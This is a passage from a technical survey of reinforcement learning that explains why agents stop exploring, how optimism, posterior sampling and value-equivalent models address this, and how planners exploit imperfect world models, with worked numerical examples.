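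which is the average evidence that one observation provides for p against q when p is true. The rival's lead of ln 3, about 1.1, lasts for roughly four trials of B. If the agent picks B at random once in a hundred steps, it recovers in about 400 steps.

The agent then has to stop, or almost stop, picking A at random. If it keeps doing so once in a hundred steps, it loses an average of 0.002 per step forever. The usual solution is to let the rate of random choices fall towards zero, but slowly enough that their total number grows without limit. A rate of 1/t at step t does this, since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T grows like ln T.

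The agent can also randomise its estimate instead of its action. Doshi and Shreve, in *Strong consistency of a modified maximum likelihood estimator for controlled Markov chains*, have the agent choose at random among all candidates that nearly maximise the likelihood. They prove that this identifies the true model under weaker conditions than any earlier method. According to *Learning to Detect an Odd Restless Markov Arm with a Trembling Hand* (2021), it is unclear whether either their condition or Mandl's is enough when there are infinitely many states.

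For the linear case, Faradonbeh and colleagues work out how large the disturbance should be. A feedback that differs from the best one by δ adds about δ² to the regret at each step. After n steps, disturbances of size δ let the agent estimate a and b separately to within about 1/(δ√n), and acting on an estimate with that error adds about 1/(δ²n) per step. The two amounts are equal when δ = n^(−1/4). They prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the total regret is then about √n and the error in the estimates shrinks like n^(−1/4). After a million steps n^(−1/4) is about 0.03, whereas an agent that could experiment freely, without also having to control the furnace well, could reduce its error at the rate n^(−1/2), which gives 0.001.

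Random actions are a poor way to reach distant states. If reaching a room takes 20 correct choices between left and right, and one mistake sends the agent back to the start, an agent choosing at random reaches the room about once in a million attempts.

### Optimism

Under certainty equivalence, the limiting model may underestimate the highest achievable average reward but can't overestimate it. Kumar and Becker noticed this in 1982, and Mete and colleagues set out their argument. Let J(θ,π) be the average reward of policy π under candidate model θ, and let π* be the best policy under the limiting model θ*. By closed-loop identification, θ* predicts the reward of π* correctly, so J(θ*,π*) equals the true reward of π*, which can't exceed the true optimum. Since J(θ*,π*) is also the highest reward achievable under θ*, the model's optimum can't exceed the true one either. Underestimates can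 persist because the agent may never try an action it underrates, whereas it will try one it overrates and discover the error.

The remedy is to overestimate the value of whatever the agent doesn't know. R-max, an algorithm that Brafman and Tennenholtz published in 2002, does this for a table of states and actions. It treats each state-action pair as unknown until the agent has tried it m times. In the model, an unknown pair leads to an imaginary state that gives the highest possible reward forever, while a known pair leads to each next state as often as the agent has observed. The agent follows the policy that is best in this model. That policy either leads to an unknown pair, which gives the agent new data, or stays among known pairs. In the second case it is close to optimal, because trying the unknown pairs looked no better even when their value was overestimated.

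R-max reaches distant states by planning a route to them. It needs at most 40m trips to reach the room behind 20 choices, because there are 40 state-action pairs, each becomes known after m tries, and every trip before the last tries at least one pair that is still unknown. A larger m raises this limit but lowers the risk of a permanent mistake. In the bandit, R-max tries A and B m times each and then keeps the one that did better. It picks the wrong action about 6% of the time with m = 25 and less than 0.1% of the time with m = 100.

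Kumar and Becker had a different method, reward-biased likelihood. The agent adopts the candidate that maximises

α(t)·ln J*(θ) + ln(probability of the data under θ),

where J*(θ) is the highest average reward achievable under θ. The weight α(t) must grow without limit, but more slowly than t. Suppose that α(t) = ln t and that the agent in the bandit is stuck on A. The true candidate promises 0.8 and the rival 0.6, so the truth's advantage in the bonus is ln t·ln(0.8/0.6), or 0.29·ln t. The rival's lead stays at 1.1, because trials of A don't affect it. At about step 46 the bonus outweighs the lead, and the agent tries B again. A candidate that promises too much can't keep the agent in the same way. The agent follows its advice and collects evidence against it at a steady rate, and this evidence eventually outweighs a bonus that grows more slowly than t.

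Mete and colleagues proved that the regret of a version of this method grows only as the logarithm of the number of steps. In their simulations, it outperformed two standard alternatives. But their formula for α(t) uses the difference in reward between the best policy and the second best, which an agent in an unknown environment wouldn't know.

Until recently, researchers had used reward-biased likelihood mainly on small problems. In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) apply it to deep learning. They observe that agents such as DreamerV3 practise certainty equivalence and inherit its weakness. DreamerV3 fits a neural network to past experience, then trains its policy on sequences the network generates. The researchers add a small term to the network's training objective to favour transitions to better-than-expected outcomes. On a benchmark of 26 Atari games with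 about two hours of play each, this raised DreamerV3's mean score from 97% to 153% of the human level.

That average exaggerates the improvement. In the paper's scores, two games, Krull and Up N Down, account for about 54 of the 55 percentage points. In Krull, the gain came from a few exceptional runs, and the typical run did worse than before. Results are mixed on games with rare rewards, where exploration matters most. The mean score in Private Eye nearly doubled but the median stayed at 100, and both versions scored zero in Freeway. The theory doesn't yet cover the method as tested, because it requires the weight on optimism to fade and the experiments kept it constant. The added term also pulls the network away from the best fit to the data, so a better score here isn't evidence of a more accurate model.

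### Posterior sampling

A Bayesian version of certainty equivalence also avoids the trap. The agent starts with a prior probability for each candidate and updates it by Bayes' rule. It draws one candidate at random according to the current probabilities, follows the best policy for that candidate for a while, and draws again. This method is called posterior sampling, or Thompson sampling, after Thompson's 1933 paper on bandits.

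If the two candidates in the bandit start out equally probable and B fails at once, the true one still has probability 0.25, so the agent draws it one time in four and tries B. Trials of A don't change the probabilities, so the chance of trying B stays at one in four until the agent tries it again. As B's successes accumulate, the agent draws the false candidate less and less often. It needs no separate rule for when to explore. Faradonbeh and colleagues show that in the linear case posterior sampling has the same rates as random disturbance, except for an extra logarithmic factor.

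### What low regret leaves unlearned

All these remedies can lead an agent to the best policy, but that doesn't require equal knowledge of every action. For bandits, Lai and Robbins proved in 1985 how little a good learner can explore. If its regret is to stay low whatever the success rates are, it must try a worse action at least about

ln T / KL(worse, better)

times in T steps. An asymptotically optimal learner is one that does no more than this in the long run. The reason for the formula is that the learner has to rule out that the worse action is really the better one. Each trial supplies KL(worse, better) of evidence on average. The evidence has to reach about ln T, because a wrong conclusion would cost an amount proportional to T.

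Suppose the success rates are 0.6 and 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.0204, so in a million steps the learner tries the worse action about ln(1,000,000)/0.0204 ≈ 680 times. Its estimate for that action has a standard error of √(0.25/680), or about 0.02. For the better action, with more than 999,000 trials, the standard error is 0.0005. Continuing to a billion steps adds only about 340 trials of the worse action and lowers the standard error of its estimate to 0.016.

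The worse an action is, the less the agent learns about it. At a success rate of 0.1, about 25 trials in a million steps are enough, which leaves a standard error of 0.06. This is sensible if the goal is reward, because trying the 0.5 action 680 times loses about 68 successes, whereas dividing trials equally would lose 50,000. But a transition model extracted from such an agent is likely to be precise for the actions the agent usually takes, fairly accurate for close alternatives and rough for everything else.

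Some environments don't allow this unevenness. In the linear case, Faradonbeh and colleagues prove that any agent whose regret grows more slowly than n learns both A and B completely, provided that A has full rank. With a single quantity, such an agent learns the sum a + bL and the best feedback L. Since L itself depends on a and b, this gives two equations for two unknowns. The exception is when a = 0, because the temperature deviation then disappears by itself at the next step. The best control is to do nothing, and an agent that does nothing never learns b. Nearly all matrices have full rank, so in this class of environments good control almost always implies an accurate model in the end. In the bandit, taking the best action gives no information about how the other one behaves.

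### Bayesian agents and AIXI

Posterior sampling uses Bayesian beliefs but doesn't plan how to learn, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent considers how an experiment now may improve its later decisions. It chooses the policy with the highest expected reward under its prior. It can still stop learning too early, and doing so may be rational.

In the bandit example, after one failure with B, the agent gives the truth a probability of 0.25. The expected reward from B is then 0.5, which is 0.1 less than from A. With γ = 0.5, the information from one trial of B would be worth at most 0.25·0.2·(0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 0.05, even if it settled the question completely. The agent therefore chooses A, its beliefs stop changing, and it chooses A for ever. A more patient agent, with γ = 0.99, stops choosing B when the probability of the truth falls below 1%, if not earlier. Five failures in a row are enough, and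 they happen in about 1 in 3,000 cases.

The best-known agent of this kind is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000 as a theoretical ideal. Its prior covers every computable environment and gives more weight to those that a short program can generate. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, though others may do better in particular environments. AIXI explores when it expects the information to be useful and stops once it is certain enough.

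AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the path it takes, and the proof works for any Bayesian agent whose prior includes the true environment. If that environment has prior weight w, the agent assigns every history at least w times its true probability. Its total log loss can therefore exceed that of the true probabilities by at most ln(1/w). For w = 1/1000, this bound is about 6.9 over all the steps the agent will ever take, so the error per step must approach zero.

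The argument applies only to histories that the agent's policy produces. Leike and Hutter (2015) write in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own actions but generally not of actions it doesn't take. For any computable policy π and small number ε, they construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. Their "dogmatic prior" gives this environment a large weight. As long as the agent follows π, the punishing environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary ones, so its probability never falls. With ε = 0.05, that probability is about 95%, so deviating is worth at most 0.048 to the agent when rewards are scaled so that values lie between 0 and 1. If following π is worth more than 0.05, the agent follows it indefinitely, however bad it is.

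Such a prior is contrived, but AIXI's definition allows it. The prior's weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. In pure prediction, the choice of language hardly matters because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter show that no such guarantee exists for an agent that acts. Another of their priors makes every policy look equally good to an agent with a fixed lifetime, though it requires a strange language whose shortest program is longer than that lifetime.

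Asymptotic optimality is a natural requirement for a learner. It means that in every environment the learner considers possible, the gap between the value of its policy and the best possible value, both measured from its current situation, shrinks to zero. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), researchers conjectured that AIXI would be asymptotically optimal with probability 1, but for some priors it isn't.

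Posterior sampling does better. In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) proved that its expected gap goes to zero for any countable set of environments that contains the true one, even if the environments aren't Markov and the agent sees only part of the state. The proof also indicates what the agent learns. The agent repeatedly draws every candidate that keeps some probability and follows that candidate's best policy. Its predictions along its path become correct, so the surviving candidates must agree with the truth about what all those policies lead to. They may still be wrong about actions that none of these policies would take.

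The guarantee has limits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which the gap doesn't vanish with probability 1. Some of the possible environments look the same until late, and the agent keeps giving up reward to test which one it is in. These tests become rare, so the average gap shrinks, but they never end. Asymptotic optimality also ignores irreversible losses. An agent that wrecks its machine while exploring can satisfy the definition, since the best possible value from a wrecked machine is low too. Leike and colleagues therefore guarantee slow-growing regret only in environments where the agent can recover from its mistakes.

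Thorough exploration can also lose more reward than it gains. In another example from the 2016 work, the agent knows that one of n actions yields only ε less reward than the best action, but it doesn't know which action is best. Over n steps, the Bayes-optimal agent keeps taking the known action and loses εn, while posterior sampling tries about half of the actions and loses about n/2. With a thousand actions and ε = 0.01, the Bayes-optimal agent loses 10 and posterior sampling loses about 500.

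Random exploration can also fix agents related to AIXI. One such agent, Self-AIXI, evaluates its actions using predictions of its own behaviour. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) adds random exploration to Self-AIXI and proves that the gap eventually becomes small. The gap doesn't reach zero because the agent keeps taking random actions. An earlier proof for Self-AIXI without random actions relied on unjustified assumptions.

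### When no candidate is true

The discussion so far has assumed that one of the agent's candidate models is true. A real agent's candidates are usually all too simple to describe its environment exactly, and then its estimate can't converge to the truth, whatever the agent does. The estimate approaches the candidate that best fits the data, so different data can lead it to a different candidate.

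Suppose a machine makes good parts with probability 0.9 when it is cool and 0.3 when it is hot, but the agent's model has a single success rate for both conditions. If the machine is cool 80% of the time, the estimate settles at 0.8·0.9 + 0.2·0.3 = 0.78. If it is cool 20% of the time, the estimate settles at 0.42. Each estimate is a correct average but is wrong for the machine in either condition.

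If the agent's actions affect the temperature, they also affect its estimate of the success rate, θ. Suppose a careful setting keeps the machine cool 80% of the time and earns 2 per good part. A quick setting keeps it cool 20% of the time and earns 1 per good part, plus 0.6 per step regardless of quality. The machine warms up and cools down slowly. The agent ignores temperature, so it compares 2θ with θ + 0.6 and prefers the careful setting when its estimate of θ is above 0.6.

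| Setting in use | Estimated success rate | Careful setting's reward in the model | Quick setting's reward in the model | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.78 | 1.56 | 1.38 | 1.56 |
| Quick | 0.42 | 0.84 | 1.02 | 1.02 |

Whichever setting the agent uses, the resulting data make that setting look better. If it uses the quick one, it loses a third of the possible reward. Brief exploration was enough to help the agent in the bandit, but it isn't enough here. When the agent tries a single careful step during quick running, the machine is usually hot, so that step also succeeds about 42% of the time and seems to confirm the estimate. The agent would have to use the careful setting long enough for the machine to cool.

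Esponda and Pouzo (2015), in *Equilibrium in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes*, call such a self-sustaining combination a Berk–Nash equilibrium. It consists of a policy, the long-run frequencies of states and actions, and a belief about the candidates, which meet three conditions:

1. The policy is optimal if the belief is correct.
2. The belief puts all its weight on candidates that minimise Σ m(s,a)·KL(P(·|s,a), P_θ(·|s,a)), where m(s,a) is the long-run frequency of action a in state s.
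3. The frequencies m are those that the policy produces in the real environment.

The errors are weighted by m, so an error in a situation the agent never meets doesn't count. The definition therefore also covers the earlier cases. When the true model is among the candidates, a best-fitting model is exactly right in every situation the agent meets but may be wrong elsewhere, as it is for the agent stuck on A.

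Esponda and Pouzo prove that, with finitely many states and actions, an equilibrium exists under mild conditions. They also show that if a Bayesian agent's behaviour stabilises, its beliefs concentrate on the candidate models that best fit the resulting data. If the agent is impatient enough, its stable behaviour is an equilibrium. To reach the same conclusion for patient agents, they also assume that the agent expects no future observation to change its beliefs. These results don't establish that behaviour will stabilise. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) uses the equilibrium to predict steady-state behaviour, which is reasonable only if a steady state exists.

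In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a seller chooses between a low and a high price. A sale today makes a sale tomorrow more likely, but the seller's model assumes that the chance of a sale depends only on the price. Suppose the prices are 2 and 3. After a sale, the next customer buys with probability 0.8 at the low price and 0.7 at the high one. After a day without a sale, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.2. If the seller always charges the low price, sales are frequent and the high price looks better in occasional tests, at 1.67 a day against 1.43. If the seller always charges the high price, sales are rare and the low price looks better. The seller's behaviour can settle only at a mixture, with the high price on 89% of days and average earnings of 1.27. Always charging the low price would have earned more, and charging the high price only after a sale would have earned 1.69. More data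 wouldn't help, because the seller keeps testing both prices and already estimates both averages correctly. The seller would need a model in which the chance of a sale also depends on whether there was one the day before.

Berk–Nash equilibria are hard to find because a tiny change in the agent's estimate can switch it to a different policy. In *A Mathematical Programming Approach to Computing and Learning Berk–Nash Equilibria*, Zhu and Han (2026) make the switch gradual by adding slight randomness to the agent's choices. They also give an algorithm that discards implausible candidates and searches more finely among the rest. They assume that every policy keeps visiting every state, which rules out traps and permanently unvisited regions.

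### The big world hypothesis

An engineer could repair the model of the machine by adding temperature to it. According to the big world hypothesis (Javed and Sutton, 2024), such repairs eventually stop being possible because the world is much bigger than any agent in it. The agent may lack the capacity to represent the best solution, let alone the truth. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues (2024) conclude that a small agent must choose which information to take in, keep and discard.

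Such an agent may do better if its model never converges but keeps adjusting to new outcomes, which researchers call tracking. Suppose the machine alternates between 80 cool steps and 20 hot ones, and the agent can still store only one number. The long-run average of 0.78 has a mean squared error of 0.058 as an estimate of the current success rate. If the agent instead moves its estimate a fifth of the way towards each new outcome, the error falls to about 0.033. This estimate fluctuates with chance successes and failures and lags after each temperature change, but it is near the current rate most of the time.

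Most formal versions of the big world hypothesis impose an explicit limit on the agent, such as how much information it can store. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) objects that such limits can be arbitrary, and instead derives the limit from the fact that the agent runs inside its environment. Because the environment includes the agent, it always has more capacity than the agent, and adding memory or computing power to the agent enlarges the environment too. On this account, an agent could never store a complete model of its world just by growing.

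## Models that predict value correctly and the rest wrongly

If an agent can't store a complete model of its world and chooses policies by their values, it can leave out whatever doesn't affect those values. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a precise standard in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

### Value equivalence

Value-based planning consists of repeating one calculation, the Bellman update. For a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state, the update is

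T_π v(s) = E[r(s,a) + γ v(s′)],

where π supplies the action a and the model supplies the reward and the next state s′. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if their updates agree for every policy in Π and every function in V. They may disagree about everything else.

Suppose an action leads to one of three states, x, y and z, with values 10, 0 and 5. The agent has no further choices in these states, so the values don't depend on its policy. The action actually leads to x or y with probability 0.5 each, but the model predicts that it always leads to z. The average value of the next state is 5 either way, so the model is value equivalent for this value function. Yet its total variation distance from the true distribution is 1, the largest possible, because it assigns all its probability to a state the action never leads to.

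The agreement holds only for these values. If the value of y rises to 8, the true average becomes 9, while the model's average stays at 5.

Only one model is right for both sets of values. The original values require 10p_x + 5p_z = 5. Since the probabilities sum to 1, the models that satisfy this are (p, p, 1−2p), with p anywhere from 0 to 0.5. Under the new values, these models give an average of 5 + 8p, which equals 9 only when p = 0.5. Two functions therefore determine all three probabilities. With n possible next states, it takes n−1 functions, provided that they are independent of each other and of the constant function. The constant function adds nothing because every model's probabilities sum to 1.

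Grimm and colleagues prove the same for whole environments. Adding policies or functions can only shrink the set of acceptable models, and the true model always stays in it. A model that is right for some functions is also right for every weighted sum of them, so only linearly independent functions narrow the set. To cover all policies, it is enough to include one policy per action that always takes that action. With m independent policies and k independent functions, the number of free parameters left in the transition function is at most

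|S|(|S||A| − mk).

With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the transition function starts with about ten million free parameters. If Π covers all ten actions, each new function removes 10,000 of them, one for every state and action, so 1,000 functions leave only the true transition function. If Π contains a single policy, 1,000 functions still leave up to nine million free parameters. If that policy is deterministic, the model has to be right only about the actions the policy takes, which is the same condition as in closed-loop identification.

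The standard is most useful when the agent's model is too simple to match the truth. Suppose the model must put a probability of 0.98 on one next state and 0.01 on each of the other two. Maximum likelihood, the usual training method, puts the 0.98 on x or y, because z never occurs in the data. With the original values, the model then predicts an average of 9.85 or 0.15. Putting the 0.98 on z makes the observed data far less probable but gives an average of 5.

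Grimm and colleagues compared the two ways of training on small problems, such as navigating four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. They limited the models' capacity and trained them on data from random actions. Planning with the value-equivalent models earned more reward, and the advantage was greatest when capacity was most limited.

### Proper value equivalence

Only the true model gives the right update for every function, but a planner doesn't need every function. *Proper Value Equivalence* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2021) requires only that each policy in Π have the same value function in the model as in the environment. Each policy's update then has to be right only for that policy's own value function, so many models can meet the requirement even when Π contains all policies.

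The factory model that swapped jams and leaks is one of these models. It gives the wrong update for a function that assigns 1 to jams and 0 to every other state, since it underestimates the chance of a jam. But no policy has that value function, because jams and leaks are always worth the same.

If all policies have their true values in a model, the best policy in the model is also the best in the environment. Grimm and colleagues show that it is enough to check deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Leaving out even one of these can break the guarantee, since it may be the only optimal policy. They also sampled a model that meets this condition for the four-room problem. In it the agent often moves diagonally, which the real environment doesn't allow, but the errors cancel and every policy keeps its correct value.

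The errors cancel only for the reward function used in training. A policy's value function is v = (I − γP_π)⁻¹r, where P_π contains the transition probabilities under that policy. If two transition matrices give the same v for every possible r, they must be identical. A model that gives every policy its exact value under every reward function therefore has the true transition function. This parallels the earlier result on reward-free exploration, where preparing for every possible reward function took far more data than preparing for one.

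### MuZero's training objective

MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and Atari games, plans with a model trained in roughly this way. It encodes the current observation as an internal state, and its model predicts the next K internal states from the actions taken. For each predicted state z, the network outputs a reward r̂(z) and a value v(z). In the simplified form that Grimm and colleagues analyse, the training loss is

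Σ (V_{t+k} − v(z_k))² + (r_{t+k} − r̂(z_k))², summed over k = 0, …, K.

Here r_{t+k} is the reward the agent actually received. V_{t+k} is the discounted sum of the next n actual rewards, plus the network's estimate of what follows them. No term compares the predicted internal state with the next observation.

"Proper Value Equivalence" proves, under a smoothness assumption, that a constant multiple of MuZero's loss is at least the squared error in proper value equivalence for one policy, the one that collected the data. A loss near zero therefore means the model is nearly right about that policy's value. Optimal planning requires the same accuracy for all deterministic policies, so the proof doesn't explain why MuZero plans well. The 2020 paper had suggested that MuZero trains on enough different action sequences and predicted quantities to cover roughly what planning needs, but this remains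 a conjecture. With past policies added to the loss, the median score on 57 Atari games was slightly higher.

The loss also has a bias if the model is stochastic, meaning that it samples the next state at random instead of computing a single one. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, traced this to the variance of the model's own samples. Suppose only x and y can follow, with values 10 and 0, and the true probability of x is 0.6. The loss compares the value of a state sampled from the model with the value of the state that really followed. If the model gives x a probability of p, the expected squared difference is

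(10p − 6)² + 100p(1−p) + 24 = 60 − 20p.

The first term is the error in the average, the second is the variance of the model's samples, and the third is the variance of the environment. The total is lowest at p = 1, so training would produce a model that always predicts x, and the predicted average would be 10 instead of 6. Voelcker and colleagues correct this by sampling the model several times to estimate the second term and then subtracting it, which moves the minimum back to p = 0.6.

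The correction doesn't fully repair the value function. Even a perfect stochastic model often samples state x when the real state was y, and training on such pairs pulls the values of x and y towards each other. The researchers therefore recommend learning the values separately with a standard method.

MuZero's own model is deterministic, so it avoids these biases. Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can be exactly value equivalent one step ahead in a stochastic environment. In the example, such a model could predict a single internal state with a value of 6, although no real state has that value. In their experiments, stochastic models still performed better in some environments.

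### Bisimulation, homomorphisms and risk

Bisimulation is an older and stricter standard. Two states are equivalent under it if every action gives the same reward in both and leads to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. Jammed and leaking machines are equivalent in this sense, so a model may merge them, but it must still predict breakdowns with the right probability. It cannot replace x and y with z, because the rewards that follow are different.

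*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* gives the example of a room with a television showing static in the background. A model that omits the static predicts every policy's value correctly, though it would predict a camera's recording poorly. Exact bisimulation treats two states as different if their rewards differ even slightly, so researchers often use bisimulation metrics, which measure how close two states are to being equivalent.

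An MDP homomorphism can also match actions that have different names. In a maze whose right half mirrors its left, going left in one half corresponds to going right in the other, so a model of one half works for both. Like bisimulation, a homomorphism preserves the probability of every sequence of rewards, so it preserves more than value.

A model that gets only the expected reward right can lead an agent that cares about risk to choose wrongly. Suppose the agent values each option at its expected reward minus a tenth of its variance, and can choose between a certain 4.5 and an even chance of 10 or 0. The gamble has an expected reward of 5 and a variance of 25, so it is worth 5 − 2.5 = 2.5 to the agent, which should take the 4.5. An agent using a model that replaces the gamble with a certain 5 would choose the gamble.

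*Distributional Model Equivalence for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (Kastner, Erdogdu and Farahmand, 2023) proves that proper value equivalence guarantees optimal planning only for agents whose preferences depend on expected total reward alone. In one example, one action always gives a reward of 0 and the other gives 1 or −1 with equal probability. With γ = 0.5, the total reward from always choosing the second action is spread evenly between −2 and 2, so it averages −1.8 in the worst tenth of cases. A model in which both actions always give 0 predicts the correct value for every policy but omits this risk.

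Kastner and colleagues propose that a model should reproduce the whole distribution of each policy's total discounted reward. They prove that such a model is sufficient for planning with any measure of risk. Learning it exactly is generally infeasible, because finitely many numbers can't describe every distribution. Their practical version matches chosen statistics, such as the mean and variance, and supports planning only for measures of risk that depend on those statistics.

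Even a model with the right distribution of total reward may have the wrong transitions. Swapping jams and leaks doesn't change that distribution, because they cost the same and take equally long to repair.

| Standard | Met if the model swaps jams and leaks? | Met if it replaces "10 or 0" with a certain 5? |
|---|---|---|
| Same value for every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Same distribution of total reward for every policy | Yes | No |
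| Bisimulation, with jams and leaks merged | Yes | No |
| Transition accuracy | No | No |

### Choosing what to model

An agent with limited capacity may be unable to represent even a value-equivalent model, and must then accept some error in value. *Deciding What to Model* (Arumugam and Van Roy, 2022) treats the choice of what to keep in the model as a compression problem.

In one example, an environment has N separate parts that all respond to the same action, and part n gives a reward of at most 1/n per step. Posterior sampling keeps experimenting until it has identified every part, however small the last rewards are. An agent could save time by learning only the first M parts. How much reward it would lose depends on how fast the rewards shrink from part to part. With N = 1,000, the first 100 parts provide at most 69% of the maximum reward. If the limit for part n were 1/n² instead, they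 could provide over 99%.

Arumugam and Van Roy's algorithm finds a suitable simplification without being told which parts matter. It uses rate-distortion theory, the branch of information theory that studies how far data can be compressed for a given loss of quality. In each episode the agent aims to learn a simplified model M̃ of the environment M, chosen to

minimise I(M; M̃) subject to E[d(M, M̃)] ≤ D.

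The mutual information I(M; M̃) measures how much information the simplified model contains about the environment. The distortion d measures how far the two are from value equivalence, and D is the most distortion the designer will tolerate. The probabilities come from the agent's current beliefs about M. In the factory, recording how breakdowns divide into jams and leaks would increase the mutual information without reducing the distortion, so the best compression omits that detail.

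Arumugam and Van Roy prove a bound on regret. Designers can use it either to fix an acceptable loss of reward and have the agent learn the simplest model that stays within that loss, or to fix the agent's capacity and have it learn the best model that capacity allows.

### Model exploitation

The best policy in the model is guaranteed to be the best in reality only if the model's values are exact. A learned model has errors, and a planner that picks the policy with the highest modeled value tends to pick one that the model overvalues. Suppose 1,000 policies are all truly worth 10, and the model's errors in their values are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The highest value in the model will be about 11.6. The model is fairly accurate for a typical policy, but it overvalues the one the planner selects by about 1.6.

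*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines the problem in terms of rankings. Let J(π) be the value of policy π in the environment and Ĵ(π) its value in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

The factory model with swapped faults becomes exploitable once each leak repair costs 4, because the model then ranks running slow above running fast, though running fast is still better in reality. Under the original rewards, the same model ranks every policy correctly, so an imperfect model isn't always exploitable, despite the paper's title.

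The paper's theorems exclude models that rank all policies as the environment does, and cases where all policies have the same value in the model or in the environment. They still cover models whose only mistake is to give equal value to two policies that differ in reality. If the agent may use non-stationary policies, which can change their rule over time, every model the theorems cover is exploitable. Suppose π is better than π′ in reality but they tie in the model. Blending π slightly with a policy that has a low value in the model, and π′ with one that has a high value, makes the π blend worse than the π′ blend in the model. If the blending is slight enough, the π blend is still better in reality.

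The same holds for stationary policies if the set of available policies contains an open set, meaning some policy together with all sufficiently small changes to its action probabilities. Suppose an agent makes two separate choices, and its policy takes the better option with probability p in the first and q in the second. The policy's true value is 2p + q, but its value in the model is p + 2q. Moving from p = q = 0.5 to p = 0.6 and q = 0.4 raises the true value from 1.5 to 1.6 and lowers the model's value from 1.5 to 1.4. The proof is based on changes like this, which raise one value and lower the other. If the open set contains none, the model and the environment must rank all policies identically.

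Restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent a reversal, because those sets of policies also contain open sets. But the theorem shows only that a reversal exists, and it may be tiny or irrelevant. In the example, p = q = 1 is the best policy both in reality and in the model, so an agent that finds the model's best policy loses no value in reality.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares model exploitation with reward hacking, in which an agent optimises a faulty reward function instead of a faulty model. Skalse and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for nearly any finite set of policies, there is a reward function that ranks the policies differently from the true one without reversing any pair. The paper proves that transition models have no such guarantee, using an environment with two states where the agent earns 1 for the right action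 and 0 for the wrong one. One policy is right in both states, another is right in only one, and a third is wrong in both. They rank in that order whatever the transition probabilities are. The guarantee fails here because no model ranks the policies differently from the environment, so the example doesn't show that exploitation is common in finite sets. It is an open question which finite sets allow a model that ranks policies differently without reversing any pair.

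### The safe horizon

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so the paper also defines ε-exploitability, which requires both differences in value to exceed ε. For this version it can guarantee safety. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the model's transition probabilities are within a total variation distance δ of the truth, then no reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) is at most

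H = [(1+ε) + √((1−ε)² + 4ε/δ)]/2.

The proof uses Lobel and Parr's tight version of the simulation lemma. A reversal larger than ε requires the model's errors on the two policies to add up to more than 2ε, so at least one error exceeds ε. The lemma rules out an error that large at horizons up to H.

If ε equals the largest reward for a single step, the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A model with an error of 0.01 is then safe up to a horizon of 11, and one with an error of 0.0001 is safe up to 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model with a hundredth of the error. The limit cannot be raised in general, because the paper constructs an environment and a model in which larger reversals appear as soon as the horizon exceeds H.

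The bound can be very conservative for a particular model because it counts every transition error, whether or not the error affects value. For the model with swapped faults, where δ = 0.15, it guarantees safety only up to a horizon of 3.6. Yet under the original rewards, that model ranks all policies correctly at every horizon, including the machine's horizon of 5.

*Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* proposes to improve the model where exploitation would do the most harm. It treats training as a game,

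min over models P̂ of max over policies π of |V_π(P) − V_π(P̂)|,

in which one player chooses the model and the other looks for the policy whose value the model gets most wrong. The paper proves that finding this policy is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, with an estimate of the model's one-step error as the reward. The agent then collects real data where the policy leads and retrains the model. In the paper's experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered for planning by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. The method requires running such policies in the real environment, which may be costly or dangerous.

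### Model errors and planning errors

When an agent does badly, the cause may be its model or the planner that uses it. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, prove that watching the agent may never reveal which. Let J* be the best achievable value, J(π̂) the value of the agent's policy, and J(π°) the value of the policy that the same planner would choose if it had the true model. Then

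J* − J(π̂) = [J* − J(π°)] + [J(π°) − J(π̂)].

The first bracket is the loss due to the planner and the second is the loss due to the model.

In the proof, an agent chooses once among three actions and can earn a reward of, say, 10. The first action never earns it, the second earns it with an unknown probability, and the third always earns it. The model predicts that none of them ever earns it. The planner compares only the first two actions and picks the first if they tie, so the agent always takes the first action and earns nothing.

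With the true model, the planner would choose the second action whenever it had any chance of success. If that action always succeeds, the entire loss of 10 is due to the model. If it never succeeds, a perfect model would not have helped, and the entire loss is due to the planner. If it succeeds 30% of the time, the model accounts for 3 and the planner for 7. The agent's behaviour and results are the same in every case, so even unlimited episodes provide no information about the split. Any estimate of the planner's share can be wrong by 5 or more on average, and no method can distinguish the two extremes more reliably than a coin toss.

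The agent tests only the model's prediction that the first action fails, and that prediction is correct. On-policy accuracy therefore can't show who is responsible, because the uncertainty is entirely about actions the agent doesn't take. Repeated trials of the second action would show this. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 400 pairs of environments that differed only in an untried action. Judging from the agent's ordinary behaviour identified the cause 50.25% of the time, while targeted trials raised this to 100%.

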